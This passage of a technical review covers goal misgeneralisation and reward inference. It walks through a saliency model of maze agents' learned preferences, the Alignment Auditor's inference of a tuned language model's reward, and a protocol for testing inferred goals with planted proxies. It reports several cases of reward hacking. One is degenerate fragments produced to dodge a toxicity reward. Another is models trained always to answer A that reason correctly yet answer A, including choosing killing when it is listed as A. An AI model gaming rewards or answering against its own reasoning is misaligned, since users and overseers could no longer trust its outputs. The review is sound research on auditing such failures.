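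Researchers have run similar tests on language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models' choices fit a single utility scale better, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds fewer circular preferences in more capable models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices doesn't show that the values carry over to new cases. The objection partly applies to the Elo test too, because both objects in a held-out pair also appear in pairs used for the fit. The test of latent policy gradients is harder, because the method has to predict the choices of agents whose behaviour wasn't used in the fit.

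### What the agents learned to value

Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things. But one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the preference depends on the particular shape. Agents trained on black objects chose by shape, and the maze walls are also black.

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the standard design for processing images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network for the yellow-line agent, which mostly followed colour. How the objects are drawn probably matters too.

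Agents kept goals they had learned in the first stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, as well as a new preference for crosses. To check that this result wasn't specific to one training pipeline, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first goal made the agent value the shared feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on another red object and then on red crosses valued red more than an agent trained only on red crosses, and valued the cross shape much less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Once a light reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that accompanies the light. In the maze, an agent that already goes for red things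 reaches red crosses from the start of the second stage, so learning about crosses would help it little.

Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the final preferences a good deal if the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference if they didn't.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

In the model, φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that describes an object, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The *latent variables* w are ten numbers that change during training. The *saliency matrix* S turns them into values for features, and an object's value is

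v = φ · Sw.

The diagonal of S sets how strongly each feature drives learning. The other entries allow for what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. If the maze contains objects a and b, the agent reaches a with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

For each training stage, the program adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase

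J = P + τ · h(P).

P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The entropy term stops P from climbing all the way to 1, so a higher τ describes a less reliable agent. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The latent variables are then

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

The formula is a projection. It gives the setting of w that is closest to the old one while making the goal worth 1/τ, so training changes the agent only as much as the new goal requires.

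S, τ and the starting value of w are the same for every agent. Together they contain 57 numbers, which an outer procedure tunes until the predicted choices match the observed ones. Each network has 4.8 million parameters.

### A worked example

Take only two features, red and cross, with S = diag(1, 2), so the cross shape is twice as salient. The goal is a red cross, φ = (1, 1), the latent variables start at zero, and τ = 0.2, so the goal's value has to reach 5. Here Sᵀφ = (1, 2), and its squared length is 5. The formula gives

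w = (5/5) · (1, 2) = (1, 2).

An object that is only red is worth 1 × 1 = 1, or 0.2 of the goal's value, and one that is only a cross is worth 2 × 2 = 4, or 0.8 of it. Doubling the saliency S quadruples the value because S affects both how far a latent variable moves and how much it then counts toward the value.

Suppose the agent now has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, and "ring" and "blue" are worth nothing. It reaches the cross with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e + 1), or 93.6%, the ring 4.7% of the time, and neither object 1.7% of the time. With τ = 0.698, the value from Brown and Young's fit, the same split of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 57% for the cross, 24% for the ring and 18% for neither. Forecasting the agent's behaviour therefore requires estimating its reliability as well as its values.

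A second stage shows where persistence and blocking come from. The table now includes diamonds, which are as salient as crosses, and blue, which is as salient as red.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

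In the third row, training on red diamonds gives red a value of 1, so a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins. The second stage adds only 4 instead of 5, with 0.8 going to red and 3.2 to the cross. It doesn't lower the value of diamonds. The agent ends up valuing a red diamond at 5.8 and a red cross at 5, so it prefers the object from its earlier training.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) link learning linear tasks in sequence to the same kind of repeated projection, and prove an upper bound on forgetting that shrinks as the learner cycles through the tasks. In the example, going back to red diamonds for a third stage would bring the values to 1.64, 3.36 and 3.2, almost removing the effect of order. Brown and Young trained agents for at most two stages, so we can't tell from their data whether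 real agents would follow this pattern.

### Comparisons with simpler models

Brown and Young measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, using a loss that is zero for a perfect match. They compared the full model with versions that each lacked one part. For the table's first column of numbers, they repeatedly fitted the model to three-quarters of the pipelines and tested it on the rest. For the other two columns, they tested the model on a type of pipeline that they had left out of the fit.

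| Model | New pipelines | Fit on one stage, predict two | Fit without distractors, predict with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

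The full model had the lowest loss in every column. When fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of choices that weren't near-ties. Accuracy falls to 79.03% when runs in which the agent reached neither object are excluded, which brings in more pairs that the agent seldom pursued.

On new pipelines, the order-blind model achieves 99% of the full model's improvement over a baseline of equal chances, and the difference is smaller than the statistical error. The model that uses only the last stage achieves 75%. Whether an agent ever trained on blue diamonds matters much more than whether it did so first or second. One reason order appears to matter so little is that it has an effect only when the goals share a feature, so averaging over all pipelines dilutes the effect. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effect of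 order.

Fitting on one-stage pipelines gives a cleaner comparison of the full and order-blind models. A single stage has no order, so both models should learn the same saliency matrix. The gap between them on two-stage pipelines, 0.185 against 0.202, then comes only from how they treat the second stage. This column is also the most useful in practice, because it shows that measurements from short training runs can predict the results of longer ones.

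Brown and Young also fitted scores directly to each agent's observed choices, which no forecast could be expected to match. The loss is 0.092 with a separate score for every object, and 0.125 if an object's score has to be the sum of a score for its colour and one for its shape. The full model, fitted to all the data, has a loss of 0.151. Assuming that scores add up therefore adds slightly more to the loss (0.033) than having to predict them from the training history (0.027).

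The version that added pairs of features did worse than the full model, but it also left out feature confusion to limit the number of parameters. It did better than the plain model without confusion, so interactions between features probably matter. Testing a model with both pairs and confusion would settle this.

### Measured weights for a candidate set

A method like ACE might return "reach red things" and "reach crosses" as candidates for an agent trained on red crosses, but it doesn't show which one the agent is more likely to follow. The shutdown theorem assumes goals are drawn uniformly, which would make the two equally likely. The saliency matrix replaces that assumption with a measurement.

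With the fitted numbers, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses, given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, will reach the cross 58% of the time, the ring 9% and neither 33%. If the designers wanted the agent to seek red things, they would know before training it that it would probably not do so. They could then use the formula to compare other pipelines, such as one with a blue cross as a distractor, and train only the most promising.

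These numbers describe a mixture of values within one agent, not the probability that an agent has one goal or the other. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. If half the agents from a pipeline sought red things and half sought crosses, the model would predict an agent with a moderate preference for both, which would describe none of them. Brown and Young reply that the symmetries in their many pipelines partly substitute for extra seeds. Symmetries help to estimate an average across agents, but someone deploying one agent also needs to know how much agents vary.

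The method also requires choosing the right features in advance, and a list of colours and shapes would have missed the colour channels that the yellow-line agents relied on. The off-diagonal entries of S could have been a clue, since training on yellow would have appeared to raise the value of red for some agents and of green for others, but a person would still have had to work out why.

All the evidence comes from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. The saliencies themselves are unlikely to carry over to another design, so anyone who changes the network would have to measure them again.

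### Related measurements in language models

Several studies from 2026 tried similar forecasts for language models, where the features are traits or values rather than colours and shapes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to increase each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other traits changed. Their tables are a counterpart to the similarity matrix SSᵀ. That matrix is symmetric, so apart from a scaling factor, training on red changes the value of crosses as much as training on crosses changes the value of red. In the language models, the effect of one trait on another correlated with the reverse effect at only 0.18 when the models were trained to imitate examples, but at 0.56 under reinforcement learning. A symmetric matrix may therefore suit reinforcement learning better. The best predictor of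 the effects of imitation training was the same experiment on other models (0.71), and the researchers conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

Human descriptions of the features don't help much. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on a set of 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would raise the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the network's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this much better (0.45). As with the red channel, what looks similar to a person may not be similar to the network.

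Some predictions do transfer between network designs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models on unsafe advice about one subject and compared their rates of unsafe answers on that subject and on others. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell close to one straight line for all the models. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. But training only the last few layers made the line for unsafe advice less steep, so the relationship depends on the training method as well as the data.

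Early preferences can survive later training in language models too, depending on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to favour one political party's answers to survey questions. A second round of imitation training on an evenly mixed set of answers removed the preference, but direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left it almost intact on an even mix. Stronger initial preferences took more opposing answers to cancel.

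*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. In Brown and Young's model, an agent's feature values determine its latent variables, so two agents with the same preferences must respond in the same way to further training. But language models in this study that behaved alike on tests of instruction following, refusal and capability changed differently under identical further training, because their earlier training had differed. The tests may have been too coarse to detect an existing difference. Either way, someone who has only the finished model, without a record of its training, can't assume that its present behaviour shows how further training will change it.

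## The Alignment Auditor: a distribution over a language model's rewards

An auditor may have no record of a language model's training but still have versions of the model from before and after a round of tuning. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer which reward would explain the difference between the two. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the tuned model as the demonstrator. Like inverse reward design, the method returns a probability distribution over rewards. Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of this distribution over successive batches of data as evidence that there is less ambiguity about which reward explains the change.

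### From pairs of completions to a posterior

In the main experiments, the team used reinforcement learning to make language models less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They then gave the tuned and untuned versions the same prompts and collected pairs of completions, each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

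A completion o becomes a list of features φ(o), which are averages of the network's internal activity over the text, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·φ(o). Before seeing any data, the method treats the weights as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and equal variance. It then counts every pair as a preference for the tuned completion, with probability

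P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ·Δφ)),

where Δφ is the tuned completion's features minus the untuned one's, and α is a fixed constant. This is the noisy judge from the theory of comparisons.

But nobody judges these completions. The tuned model's completion counts as preferred even if it is the more toxic of the two, and anything else that tuning changed, such as length or tone, can also receive a weight.

Comparing the two versions makes sense because tuning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the best policy under such a penalty, for which

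R(o) = β · log(tuned probability of o / untuned probability of o) + a constant for each prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a completion that tuning made 20 times as likely has a reward 0.3 above that constant. In principle, then, unlimited samples would determine the reward of any completion both models can produce, up to the constant. Ambiguity returns when the pairs are limited and the reward has to be a sum of features that vary together.

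There is no simple formula for the posterior distribution of the weights, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian in which all the weights are independent. For each weight, the program adjusts a mean and a variance to make the observed pairs likely while keeping the distribution close to the prior. It processes the pairs in five equal rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

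### What the audit recovered

The table gives results for two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Helpfulness is a second task, whose true reward is another automatic model. *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
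| Chance that a good text outscores a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1285 | −778 | −1184 |

The inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic text fairly well. The two groups' average rewards are 1.3 standard deviations apart for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. Calibration generally improved with size among models of up to a billion parameters. But from 1 to 8 billion, calibration on pairs got slightly worse for both tasks, while calibration on single texts improved for toxicity and worsened for helpfulness.

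For the smaller model on toxicity, Bou and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 0.752 and a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.053. These figures can't describe the same predictions, because a wrongly ranked pair has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.752 would make the Brier score at least 0.062. They rescale the probabilities before measuring reliability, which probably explains the mismatch, but good calibration after rescaling is weaker evidence about the inferred reward than good calibration without it.

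To test the inferred reward in practice, Bou and colleagues trained the untuned model with the posterior's mean as its reward. When they used the first round's mean, the model hacked the reward, avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With means from later rounds, its completions stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did when the original classifier provided the reward.

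The Alignment Auditor attributes this improvement to the narrower posterior. But the training used only the posterior's mean, so the width had no direct effect. By the second round, the mean also reflected twice as many pairs, and an ordinary estimate of a single reward from those pairs might have worked just as well.

### When two features always move together

A posterior can shrink without the ambiguity going away. For example, the reward in the corridor could be θ_c·c + θ_w·w, where the input c is for being at the coin and w is for being at the wall. When the coin is always in cell 5, the data depend only on the sum of the two weights.

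Both weights start with variance 1. Suppose the comparisons reduce the variance along the sum direction, in which both weights rise or fall by the same amount, to 0.01. Along the difference direction, in which one rises as the other falls, it is still 1. The variance of θ_c − θ_w is therefore 2, as it was before anyone collected data. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [0.505, −0.495; −0.495, 0.505] and Σ⁻¹ = [50.5, 49.5; 49.5, 50.5].

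Margossian and Saul prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) that the best-fitting independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance equal to 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. Here each variance is 1/50.5, or about 0.02, so the reported variance of the difference is about 0.04.

| Variance of | Prior | True posterior | Independent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
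| Difference between the weights | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Reward at the coin and the wall together | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reward at the coin, away from the wall | 1 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

The true posterior is a long, thin ridge, along which a higher coin weight offsets a lower wall weight. An independent Gaussian can stretch only along the two axes, so one nearly that long would put much of its probability off the ridge. The fitting procedure heavily penalises probability where the true posterior has almost none, so the best fit is a small round patch in the middle. Its variance for θ_c is what would remain if θ_w were known exactly, so it understates the uncertainty when θ_w is unknown.

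Suppose the posterior mean gives both weights a value of 1. The rewards (2, 0), which counts only the coin, and (0, 2), which counts only the wall, fit the comparisons exactly as well as the mean does. Both are plausible under the true posterior, at 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, but under the independent Gaussian they are 10 standard deviations away. The candidate set therefore excludes both the intended reward and the proxy, and keeps only rewards that weight the coin and the wall about equally.

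More data of the same kind makes this worse. If the variance along the sum direction falls to 0.0001, the reported variance of the difference falls to 0.0004, while the true variance is still 2. The last two rows of the table also show why the reported variance can fail as a warning. When the agent reaches the coin away from the wall, which is a new situation, the true uncertainty is 25 times higher than in training, but the uncertainty reported by the independent Gaussian is half what it was in training.

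Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general rule. If the data depend on the unknowns only through some quantity, here the sum, then the data don't change the distribution of the unknowns given that quantity. His example is an HIV survey with 36 of 787 test results missing. Without an assumption about why they are missing, more surveys with the same gap would never show what share of the missing results were positive. Likewise, if a proxy feature and the intended one always move together in the training pairs, the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

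Features inside a language model are seldom perfectly correlated, so the error should be smaller for them, though it can still be large. Margossian and Saul show that when there are many weights and every pair has a posterior correlation of 0.9, the independent Gaussian gives each weight about a tenth of its true variance. In their tests on non-Gaussian posteriors, it underestimated the variances on average but not in every case.

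### Why the log-determinant falls

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by its log-determinant, which for independent weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. They describe a steady fall as concrete evidence of less ambiguity and say that a rise would flag conflicting data. But at the best fit their model doesn't allow a rise. The variance of weight j changes in each round according to

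1/new variance = 1/old variance + α² Σ p(1 − p) Δφⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the round's pairs, p is the predicted probability for a pair, and p(1 − p) is averaged over the posterior. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the variance can only shrink or stay the same.

Contradictory data can shrink the variance more than consistent data does. Suppose a weight starts with variance 1, and 100 pairs each differ by 1 in that feature, with α = 1. If the pairs clearly agree and p is 0.95, the variance falls to 0.17. If the preferences are random, p stays near 0.5 and the variance falls to 0.04. A falling log-determinant therefore reflects how much data the method has processed, and it would fall even if the pairs contained no consistent preference.

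On the smaller Llama model, the log-determinant fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. The narrower posterior was no better at ranking pairs (accuracy was 0.760 with one round and 0.752 with five), although the five-round reward separated single texts a little better. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in five batches. The gap in log-determinant therefore reflects the approximation or the fitting procedure if the single round used all the pairs, but if it used only a fifth of them, more data would produce the gap even without separate rounds.

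The size of these numbers is also misleading, because each is a sum over thousands of weights. The smaller model represents text with 2,048 features, so the drop of 701 corresponds to each weight's variance falling by about 29% on average. The larger model has 4,096 features, so its log-determinant of −1285 is −0.31 per feature, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model's −897. If both models started from the same prior, the larger one's weights are less certain on average, even though its log-determinant is lower.

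An approximation that keeps the correlations would avoid the error in the corridor. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (2024) proves that if the true posterior has a suitable symmetric shape, such a fit recovers the correlations exactly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix for the same kind of linear reward. For 2,048 features, the matrix takes about two million numbers, which is few compared with the language model's parameters.

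Changing the measure of fit would help less. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies measures under which an independent Gaussian matches each weight's variance. In the corridor, each weight would then have the correct variance of 0.505, but the difference would have a variance of 1.01 instead of 2, and the sum would have a variance of 1.01 instead of 0.02.

With the full matrix, an auditor could look for directions in which the posterior is still as wide as the prior. Along each such direction, the pairs don't determine how the reward trades features off against each other. In the corridor, the direction would be "more coin, less wall", which suggests testing a level where the coin and the wall are apart.

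### The correlation of 0.989

Bou and colleagues also found that the variance of the inferred reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. They conclude that the variance measures the model's uncertainty and reliably identifies unfamiliar inputs.

Most of this correlation probably follows from the choice of a linear reward. With independent weights, the variance of a text's reward is

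Σ σⱼ² φⱼ²,

where σⱼ² is the variance of weight j. The features are standardised, so if the weights have similar variances, this is roughly a constant times the squared distance from the average training text. A quantity and its square are themselves highly correlated. If distances are spread evenly between some value and three times that value, the correlation is 0.99.

The paper uses a Mahalanobis distance, which can also adjust for correlations between features, and that adjustment would weaken the match. But the formula has the same form before training on any pairs, when every σⱼ² equals the prior variance. Computing the correlation using only the prior would show how much of the 0.989 comes from learning.

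Distance from the training data can still be a useful warning. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) defines the uncertainty of a linear reward as such a distance, √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the text's list of features and M summarises the features of the training texts. In tests with a known true reward, this uncertainty tracked the gap between the learned and true rewards. Because M includes the correlations between features, this measure would be high in the corridor at the coin when the coin is away from the wall.

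Bou and colleagues also tested for shortcuts by inserting irrelevant marker words into prompts. The reward's variance distinguished outputs with markers from clean ones with a score of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The mean reward scored 0.63–0.70 and a toxicity classifier 0.55–0.58. This shows that the variance detects unusual text. But they didn't plant a shortcut in the training pairs, for example by pairing a marker word with the tuned completions. The method would have been trained on such a marker, and Bou and colleagues expect a model that has learned a shortcut to be overconfident about it, so the variance might not reveal the shortcut.

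### Methods that recover a single reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, recovered one linear reward from each of two detoxified models. The method searches for weights that score the tuned model's non-toxic text above the untuned model's toxic text by a clear margin, and penalises a wrong ranking more heavily. The rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 88.52% for one with 410 million. However, the training texts were already sorted by toxicity, so the experimenters had specified in advance which difference the method should find.

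The Alignment Auditor also uses the recovered reward in a new round of tuning. For the smaller model, this reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% after the original tuning. A reward recovered from a badly tuned model was no better than chance, and training on it raised the probability to 16.51%.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text and others gave large rewards for non-toxic text. The team sees this variety as a strength because it lets a practitioner choose among the rewards. But much of it may be harmless, since adding a constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxic text into a reward for non-toxic text without changing which completion scores higher. Snapshots from one training run are also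 unlikely to cover the rewards that would behave differently on new prompts.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method recovered better rewards for detoxified models than earlier methods did. But it can't expose a perfect proxy, because one that ranks every training pair correctly produces no failures to learn from.

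Beigi and colleagues also infer a single reward, but they split it into parts that a person can inspect. They train one network to pick out the tuned model's response from a group in which all the others came from the untuned model. A second network breaks the reward into a sum of features. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, the researchers supply a few known examples of it and look for features that contribute unusually much to the reward in those examples.

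The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and the flagged features detected hacked outputs with over 90% precision. All the tests used known kinds of reward hacking, such as padding answers. Someone who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't supply examples of it. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can explain the same behaviour and aim only for one that explains it well, so their method doesn't show other rewards that fit equally well.

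### When the right answer was always A

None of these audits used a model whose training labels all fitted two different goals. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained such models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct option was always A, so "choose A" was a perfect proxy, much like "run to the right" in CoinRun. In the other version, the position of the correct option varied. Every label was right in both versions.

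On 135 test questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, got about 67% right after training with the correct answer in varied positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got about 26% right, roughly chance, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 82% to 31% between the same two conditions. Larger Qwen models were less prone to learn the proxy of choosing A and kept most of their accuracy, so size alone doesn't determine which goal a model learns.

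Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. A check on the numbers in its reasoning found this pattern in 19% of its test answers, while another language model judging the answers found it in 66%. The two checks use different criteria, but both found far lower rates after training with varied answer positions (0% and 6%, respectively).

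The proxy also carried over to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with varied positions. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and by doing honest work, it picked killing in 84% of samples if that was option A and never if it was option B. After a further 200 training steps with varied positions, two of the three copies of this model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

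These models would be a demanding test for the Auditor, because the experimenters know which proxy they planted. If an auditor used only questions with the answer at A, "correct" and "A" would go together in every pair, like the coin and the wall. Shuffling the answer positions would separate them, but the Auditor's features are averages over the whole completion. In a 100-token answer with correct reasoning, the final letter contributes only about 1% of each average, so the inferred reward could easily favour sound arithmetic and miss the choice of A.

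## How to test whether an inferred set is right

A *planted proxy*, such as "choose A" in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, makes it possible to check any method that infers rewards, because the experimenters know what it should find. They still have to decide what would make a candidate set right, and someone who proposes such a set may be making any of three claims:

- The set contains the rewards that agents trained on the data actually learn.
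- Developers can use it to tell, before deployment, which training pipelines will produce agents that misgeneralise.
- It shows them which extra data to collect.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. Suppose a method returned "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" for every version of CoinRun, even versions where the coin moves in every level. The set would usually contain the goal the agents had learned, but developers couldn't use it to tell a risky version from a safe one. Conversely, the shutdown theorem predicts a kind of harm without identifying the reward that any agent has learned. A wrong candidate can also lead developers to useful data. If the set contained "reach the right-hand end" and "reach small yellow things", developers could separate the two with levels where the coin has moved, and those levels also expose the proxy.

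### A test with a planted proxy

An experiment that checks the first two claims could go as follows:

1. Choose an intended reward and build a proxy into the training data, for example by putting every coin at the right-hand end.
2. Give the inference method the training data and nothing else. The person who runs it should not know which proxy the data contain.
3. Freeze the candidate set and its weights. Only then work out what each candidate predicts in the held-out environments.
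4. Train many agents on the same data, changing only the random seed.
5. Put the agents in held-out distinguishing environments and record what they do.
6. Compare their behaviour with the frozen predictions.

The freeze matters because someone who has watched agents run past coins will easily find "move right" among a method's outputs.

A test with too few agents can miss rare proxies. If one agent in ten follows a proxy, testing 29 agents gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one in a hundred does, the same chance requires 299 agents.

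A search for distinguishing environments can supply the test levels, but it should do more than separate the candidates from each other. Otherwise, an agent that follows an unlisted proxy could appear to follow a listed one. For example, "move right" looked like "reach the end wall" until Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through.

The experimenters also have to separate agents that misgeneralise from those that are merely incompetent, such as one that keeps falling into pits. They should set the criterion for this before they see any results.

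The experiment needs two kinds of control. In the first, the coin moves freely during training, so the data contain no planted proxy and any warning is probably a false alarm. In the second, the data contain a proxy that this learner ignores, perhaps because it is hard to see. A method that lists everything compatible with the labels will include that proxy, but a method that predicts what agents learn should give it little weight.

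A series of training sets in which the proxy ranges from perfect to absent can show whether a method's warnings weaken at the right rate. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved in training. Shah and colleagues varied how far it could move, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also got coins placed anywhere in the level. The first series can catch a method that stops warning too early because it drops a reward at the first contradicting label, since some agents still follow a proxy that a few labels contradict. The second can catch a method that warns whenever the coin has never appeared on the left, since it would warn about Shah's agent, which needed no warning.

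The third claim needs a separate comparison. Two teams could each get 200 extra labelled levels from a generator that moves the coin in 2% of the levels it makes. The first team draws its levels at random and would get about four with a moved coin, while the second picks the levels where the candidates disagree most and might get 200. Both teams then retrain their agents, and the candidate set was useful if the second team's agents misgeneralise less often.

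### How test data can leak the answer

Armstrong and colleagues gave ACE unlabelled images from levels like those in the final test. Even without labels, such images show which features that went together in training will later appear separately. If the coin moves while the background stays the same, that is a good reason to consider the coin but no reason to consider the background.

Developers rarely know in advance what will change after deployment. A fair test would therefore run the method without unlabelled data, with unlabelled levels that contain the planted change (moved coins), and with unlabelled levels where only other things change, such as the scenery and monsters. A method that succeeds only after seeing moved coins can still be useful for adapting to a change that has already happened, but that result doesn't show that it can anticipate one.

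The experimenters' choices can also leak the answer. If the data contain exactly two plausible goals, asking for exactly two candidates is a hint. Tuning the method's settings on the test levels also leaks information. A language model that proposes candidate rewards may have been trained on text about CoinRun, and could then reproduce the published proxy without inferring anything. Testing it would require a new game with an arbitrary pairing of goal and proxy that nobody has written about.

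### Coverage and the set that contains everything

*Coverage* is the share of trained agents whose behaviour in the held-out environments is predicted by at least one member of the candidate set. Measuring it requires a standard for a successful prediction, such as matching an agent's choice in at least 18 of 20 levels.

Coverage alone is easy to maximise. In the five-cell corridor, 1,048,576 reward functions with values of 0 or 1 match the training labels. Whichever way an agent walks when the coin is in cell 2, some of those functions make that walk optimal, so the full set has perfect coverage for any set of agents and therefore predicts nothing. Under a test of behaviour, the all-zero reward achieves the same result alone because it makes every walk optimal, so a candidate should count only if it predicts a definite choice.

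Experimenters have to report *set size* next to coverage, because a larger set covers more agents by luck. They should measure size by the number of different predictions in the set, not the number of reward functions, since "1 for the coin" and "10 for the coin" predict the same behaviour. Suppose each of the 20 levels offers two choices and a candidate's predictions are random guesses. Its chance of getting at least 18 right is 211 in 1,048,576, or 0.02%. Two such candidates would cover about one agent in 2,500 by luck, but a thousand would cover 18% of agents. Experimenters can correct for this by comparing each candidate set with a random set of the same size.

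A more serious problem is that agents may not follow one reward at a time. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn and colleagues) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursue a mixture of possible goals, and that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues. Mini and colleagues studied a maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. That network would fail the 18-of-20 standard for both goals, even if both were in the set.

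One remedy is to use the weighted set to predict probabilities and check their *calibration*, for example whether agents make the choices given a 70% probability about 70% of the time. Good average calibration can hide large differences between seeds, so the experimenters should also compare the predicted and actual differences between agents. They could test calibration on Brown and Young's 298 existing maze agents, but these are less suitable for comparing differences between agents because each agent has one seed.

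### Missed and false warnings

Developers need a rule for when a candidate set should trigger a warning. They might flag a pipeline if at least 20% of the total weight is on candidates whose optimization would lead to low intended reward in the held-out environments. Lowering that threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms.

In an invented example, experimenters build 100 pipelines, and 35 of them produce agents that misgeneralise. The method flags 60 pipelines, including 30 of those 35.

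| | Misgeneralised | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The method missed 5 of the 35 pipelines that misgeneralise (14%) and wrongly flagged 30 of the 65 that do not (46%). Half of the flagged pipelines misgeneralise, compared with one in eight of the others. Flagging 60 pipelines at random would have caught 21 true cases on average, nine fewer than the method caught. With only 35 true cases, the method's long-run detection rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 94%.

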